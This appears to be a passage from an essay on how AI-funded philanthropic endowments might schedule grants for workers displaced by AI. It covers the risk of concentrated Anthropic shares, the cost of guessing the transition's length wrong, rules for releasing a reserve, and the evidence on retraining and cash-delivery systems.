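| November 30 (close) | $106.45 | $90.1bn |
| December 3 (close) | $121.04 | $102.5bn |

The prices up to November 23 are from Canelakes. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the shares fell below the offer price on November 24. The low and the November 30 close are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December 3 close is from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

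The stake gained $40 billion in less than two weeks, as much as Berger thinks all the AI donors might give in a year. To give away $8.5 billion, a fund would have had to sell 13.6% of its shares at the lowest price but only 8.3% on December 3.

These movements are almost no evidence of whether the hedge works, because there was no sudden change in job losses to compare them with. They do show the risk of relying on one company. On November 19, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On November 23, its shares fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose about 6%. A fast transition could make AI companies as a group far more valuable and still leave Anthropic behind, so shares in several AI companies and their suppliers would be a safer hedge.

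A large fund also can't sell all its shares at the market price. The Public Benefit Fund has almost as many shares as Anthropic's whole offering of 980 million. If it sold them all in a few weeks, it would probably push the price down. It could reduce this risk by selling some shares every quarter and keeping enough cash or short-term government bonds to cover the next two years of planned grants.

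#### Lock-ups and revocable pledges

A hedge is useful only if the owner can sell it when need rises, and a lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after a company lists. For most holders of Anthropic shares, the lock-up ends by May 17, 2027, but it could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. For most of the founders' shares, it ends by November 18, 2027, or possibly earlier, after the third-quarter results.

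These dates matter a great deal to a charity that plans to spend the money in early 2027, but little if the period of peak need begins in 2030. Donors can't take advantage of a high price until the restrictions end, and the price may fall when many holders become free to sell at once.

Waiting also gives the founders more time to withdraw their pledges. If they withdrew 10% of the remaining money each year, roughly the rate at which individual donors abandon their commitments, only 59% would be left after five years. The investments would have to grow about 1.7-fold to make up for the loss. The rate may be much lower for these founders, who pledged publicly.

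MacAskill and Davidson discuss guarding against this by irrevocably handing control of the money to an independent foundation with its own constitution. The foundation could keep the AI shares as a hedge and sell them when need rose.

Reich thinks donor-advised funds let people claim a tax benefit and then leave the money idle, so he suggests that donors who use them commit to giving away perhaps 10% or 20% a year. That would prevent hoarding, but at 20% a year, before investment returns, only about half the money would remain after three years. A donor saving for a window in 2030 would need a different commitment, such as giving away a small share at first and a much larger one once many people begin to lose their jobs.

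## Choosing a plan when the length is unknown

A funder who can't tell whether a peak in need will last five years or twenty still has to choose a schedule. It helps to first estimate how much harm each mistake would do. In the 40-year illustration, planning for the wrong length does as much harm as losing almost a fifth of the endowment. A schedule halfway between the two plans does as much harm as losing about 5% of it, whichever length turns out to be right.

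### The cost of a wrong guess

The illustration has 60 units of need, of which the transition adds 20. The earmark rule gives each year a share of the endowment equal to its share of that need, so a funder who expects the wrong need curve gives some years too much and others too little.

To price this mistake, compare the fund with a smaller one that has the right plan. The loss is the share of the endowment that the smaller fund could do without and still do as much good. With logarithmic returns, it is:

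loss = 1 − e^(−D), where D = sum over all years of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a year's true share of the need, and q is the share of the endowment planned for that year. D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another.

The formula comes from John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that a gambler who bets repeatedly on horse races should divide the stake in proportion to each horse's chance of winning. In the funder's version, years take the place of horses. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) points out that this strategy does not depend on the payouts, just as the earmark rule does not depend on investment returns. Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, proves that an investor with the wrong probabilities falls short of the best expected log-wealth by exactly the relative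 entropy.

Suppose a funder plans for a 20-year window starting now, but the window lasts only five years.

| Years | Share of need (p) | Planned share of endowment (q) | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25/60 | 10/60 | 0.382 |
| 6–20 | 15/60 | 30/60 | −0.173 |
| 21–40 | 20/60 | 20/60 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.209 |

The loss is 1 − e^(−0.209), or about 19%. A $100 billion fund with this plan does as much good as an $81 billion fund with the right one. The same calculation gives the other results.

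| Plan | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year window now | 5-year window now | 19% |
| 5-year window now | 20-year window now | 18% |
| Average of the two schedules | 5-year window now | 5% |
| Average of the two schedules | 20-year window now | 5% |
| 5-year window now | 5-year window, ten years later | 42% |
| 20-year window now | 20-year window, ten years later | 11% |

The averaged schedule earmarks 29% of the endowment for years 1–5, 37.5% for years 6–20 and 33% for the rest. This differs from a plan for a window of average length. A funder who planned for a ten-year window would lose 11% if it lasted five years and 9% if it lasted twenty, about twice as much as with the averaged schedule. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to planning for a seventeen-year compromise therefore does not apply to averaging schedules.

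The arrival date matters most when the window is short. If a five-year window opens ten years late, it does not overlap with the planned one, whereas a 20-year window still overlaps for ten years. Averaging the schedules for the two arrival dates would cut the loss to 11% for the short window and 3% for the long one. A funder who expects a short transition should therefore work hard to estimate when it will start, while a rough date is enough for one who expects a long transition.

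These losses are small partly because the fund in the illustration also meets normal need. A fund that helps only displaced workers can lose much more. If it plans for 20 years and the window lasts five, it has three-quarters of its money left when the need ends, so it loses 75%. If it plans for five years and the window lasts 20, it has nothing for the last 15, which counts as a total loss under the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two plans reduces these losses to 38% and 25%.

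The calculation assumes that the funder never changes the schedule, even when it is obviously wrong. It also assumes the same total need in every case, although a longer transition could easily cause more. Finally, it assumes logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly than that, as it probably does for cash grants, a mistake in timing does less harm.

### Turning weights into a schedule

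The next step is to put a probability on each length. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a similar problem in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, where he considers the arrival date of transformative AI so uncertain that his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He warns against choosing a convenient date just because experts consider it credible, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it may last until the change is under way. Both warnings also apply to duration.

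The funder then averages the need curves, weighted by probability, and applies the earmark rule to the result. With logarithmic returns, this gives the best expected outcome of any schedule fixed in advance. If total need differs between cases, the funder should average units of need rather than percentage shares, so that cases with more need have more influence.

Even an unlikely window should get some money. A funder who is 80% confident in the 20-year window would lose 1% with the weighted schedule if that window occurred and 12% if the five-year window did. Planning only for the 20-year window would lose nothing if it occurred, but 19% if the five-year window did.

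The same average can include uncertainty about when the window opens. Suppose a funder thinks four cases are equally likely: a window of five or 20 years, starting now or in year 11. The average earmarks 19% of the endowment for years 1–5, 10% for years 6–10, 21% for years 11–15, 12.5% for years 16–20 and 37.5% for the rest. The loss is 15% if the five-year window opens now and 12% if it opens in year 11. For the 20-year window, the losses are 3% and 8%.

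#### A core and a reserve

The two plans spend most of the money on the same schedule. For a $60 billion fund, before investment returns, the plan for a five-year window spends $5 billion a year in years 1–5 and $1 billion a year afterwards. The plan for a 20-year window spends $2 billion a year through year 20, then $1 billion a year. Both therefore spend at least $2 billion a year in the first five years and at least $1 billion a year from then through year 40, when the money runs out. That shared spending adds up to $45 billion.

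The other $15 billion, the reserve, is best spent in years 1–5 if the window is short and in years 6–20 if it is long. Under the averaged schedule, the funder spends $1.5 billion from the reserve in the first year, half of what the short plan would take. With $2 billion from the core, first-year grants total $3.5 billion.

If a funder learns after two years which case is true, and then divides the remaining money in proportion to the remaining need, the loss falls from about 5% to about 1% in both cases. On average, that improvement is worth about $2 billion to a $60 billion fund. For a fund that helps only displaced workers, the loss falls from 38% to 5% in the first case and from 25% to 7% in the second.

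The answer may not be clear in two years, but these figures show why the funder should not commit the whole reserve at the start.

### Rules for releasing the reserve

A release rule sets out in advance what evidence will change the rate of spending, how long it has to last and how much money will follow. Without one, a board has to settle all this during a crisis. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, a recent forum post by a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat, argues that global health and climate funders failed to prepare for a roughly even chance that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, so cuts to US aid and climate programmes caught many of them off guard.

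A rule for the $15 billion reserve could use the indicators that distinguish a fast transition from a slow one, such as layoffs of experienced workers in several industries. The details below are illustrative.

| Evidence | What happens to the reserve |
|---|---|
| At least two indicators point to a short window for two quarters in a row | The fund spends the rest by the end of year 5 |
| The indicators disagree or are unclear | The fund continues to spend $1.5 billion a year |
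| No indicator has pointed to a short window by the end of year 3 | The fund spreads the rest evenly until year 20 |

Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for governments in its Economic Policy Framework. Some measures would start now, with unemployment at around 5%. Governments would expand temporary income support and retraining if unemployment reached around 10%, and consider lasting redistribution if it passed its historical peaks. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is regularly measured and widely understood.

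A funder should not rely on that rate alone. Suppose 12 out of every 100 workers have no job, and five of those 12 give up looking. The official rate would then be seven out of a labour force of 95, or 7.4%. A 10% trigger would not be met, even though 12 people need work. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

More detailed data could help direct money to particular groups. In July 2026, California began publishing a monthly count of unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI, broken down by region, industry and age (California Employment Development Department, *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker*, 2026). But graduates who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits, so the tracker could miss the slowdown in hiring young people.

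New York's layoff notices are another early signal. They give workers time to look for other jobs, so a funder could also act on them early. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* reports that the governor directed the state to add a checkbox to the notices for employers to mark if AI caused the job losses. The checkbox is less useful than the notices, since employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable.

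### Sorting grants by how they fare at each length

The core should pay first for work that is useful whether the window is short or long.

| Grant | If the window lasts about 5 years | If it lasts about 20 years | Where the money should come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Gives early warning of a surge | Shows which occupations are affected next | Core, from the start |
| Tested ways of delivering cash | Essential, as there is little time to build them | Useful for each new group, but needs upkeep | Core, from the start |
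| Retraining capacity | Much of it may come too late | Valuable if there are jobs to train for | Small trials from the core, then more if they work |
| Direct relief | The largest cost | A moderate cost every year | Core for the minimum, reserve for a surge |

#### Measurement

If better data made it possible to identify the right case after two years, the benefit to the $60 billion fund would justify spending far more than the $50 million a year that a large survey programme might cost.

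Governments have been slow to collect these data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on work. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, and rules requiring AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their staff. Private funders could start sooner, for example by paying researchers to follow displaced workers and find out how many have jobs six months later. California built its tracker with the California Policy Lab, a university research centre. Funders could help other states do the same.

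#### Tested ways of delivering cash

The pandemic showed what can happen when a government tries to send a lot of money through a neglected system. In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, Evermore (2026) describes how new US unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million in spring 2020. Nearly every state's computer system crashed. Congress had provided an extra $1 billion for administration, but too late to prepare the states for the surge. Criminals then flooded the new programmes with false claims, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud.

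The programmes still paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and Evermore considers them a remarkable success. She argues for repairing the system before the next crisis, because adding new programmes to a weak system caused many of the problems.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also prefers unemployment insurance to a new universal income, because unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that the system is meant to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a major structural change. Better claims systems would help however long the transition lasted, but if it took 20 years, many people would need support after their benefits ran out. A funder should therefore also test a way to pay people whom unemployment insurance does not cover.

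#### Retraining capacity

The biggest AI-funded givers could afford training vouchers for all 8 million people in the largest backlog of the earlier example, but the record of the main US retraining programme suggests that not all of them would make a good transition. That programme, which operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), gives vouchers to about 200,000 people a year at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. At that price, vouchers for 8 million people would cost $20 billion.

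*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (May 2026) examines more than 23 million records of WIOA participants from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% received any training. Most of the others got lighter help, such as career counselling or job matching. Among participants whose records had enough job detail, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

The study scores each person from −1 to 1. Half the score reflects the change in pay, and half reflects whether the new job involves less of the routine work that earlier forms of automation tended to replace. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Among people who received training, 61% had a positive score, compared with 58% of those who did not. When the researchers matched trainees with similar people who had no training, the trainees did very slightly worse.

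Apprenticeships had better results. About 71% of apprentices had a positive score, and they did better than similar participants in the matched comparison. But apprentices made up only about 1% of the people who received training. Every apprenticeship requires an employer willing to take someone on, and employers may offer fewer places just when AI is displacing the most workers. A funder can pay for courses and wage subsidies, but it can't create demand for trained workers just by spending more.

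These results have serious limits. Only about 1% of the records contained the occupation data needed for the detailed scores. The researchers also left out people with no recorded pay after the programme, which probably makes the results look too good. They followed people for only a year, so they would miss later pay gains, and they measured routine work instead of exposure to AI. They stress that their findings describe WIOA as it operates now, not retraining in general.

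*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same programme. It compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

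The two studies use different measures, so both could be right. Training may raise pay without moving most people out of routine work. Neither study can fully rule out that people who choose to train are more motivated. If motivation explains part of the gain, a programme for millions of people would achieve less per person.

Earlier randomized trials avoid this problem, and they found weak effects. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, reports that a trial of a federal programme from 1987 to 1992 found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. In a trial of WIOA's predecessor, one-to-one counselling helped, but training had no positive effect within 30 months. Private programmes that train people for a particular industry have much better results, but Jacobs warns that they may change who gets good jobs without increasing the number of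 good jobs.

A funder should therefore begin with counselling and small programmes run with employers, and expand them only if participants find better jobs than similar people who did not take part. It could also learn from others, such as RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help workers adapt to AI. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million, and that its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. By late October, it had commitments of over $735 million and planned to test ways to support and retrain workers, according to Allen (2026) in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate funding*.

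#### Direct relief

Direct relief, such as cash for rent and food, is the easiest kind of grant to increase quickly once a payment system works, so it is the best use for most of the reserve.

### How these plans fail

#### The trigger comes too late

The US already has a programme, Extended Benefits, that automatically lengthens unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

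Money can also arrive weeks after the government decides to send it. On August 8, 2020, President Trump announced a weekly supplement to unemployment benefits. When its funding ran out on September 5, fewer than half the states had set it up.

A funder can reduce this risk by spending part of the reserve before the evidence is clear. Suppose the $60 billion fund faces a five-year window but takes two years to recognise it. If it spends only the core in those two years, it loses about 6%, even if it then adjusts perfectly. If it starts with the averaged schedule, it loses about 1%.

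#### The fund never releases the reserve

Boards can always find a reason to wait for another quarter's data, particularly when the indicators disagree. If the $60 billion fund never spent its $15 billion reserve, the loss would be 32% with a five-year window and 29% with a 20-year one. Both losses exceed the reserve's 25% share of the endowment because the reserve would have gone to the years of greatest need.

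Releasing money should therefore be the default. Under the illustrative rule, the fund spends some of the reserve every year even if no indicator moves, and the board would have to vote to hold money back and publish its reasons. A fund that expects a later window can schedule its first release later, but it still needs to set a date.

#### Grantees lose their funding when the surge ends

In the plan for a five-year window, grants fall by 80% between year 5 and year 6. A charity that had hired permanent staff for the surge would have to lay off most of them, possibly while many of its clients were still looking for work.

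The fund loses little by reducing its spending gradually. Suppose it spends $5 billion a year for three years, $4 billion a year for the next two, $2 billion a year for two more and then $1 billion a year. The total is the same, the fund never cuts its grants by more than half in one year, and the loss is 1.4%. The fund can also tell grantees the end date at the start and put most of the surge into cash payments, which need fewer permanent staff.

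Core grants need steadier funding. In 2021, Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud in unemployment insurance and make payments faster and fairer. Congress halved that funding in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. Evermore argues that a large one-time payment could never have fixed the system. A funder of a new payment system should therefore set aside enough to maintain it until the window opens, even if that takes ten years.
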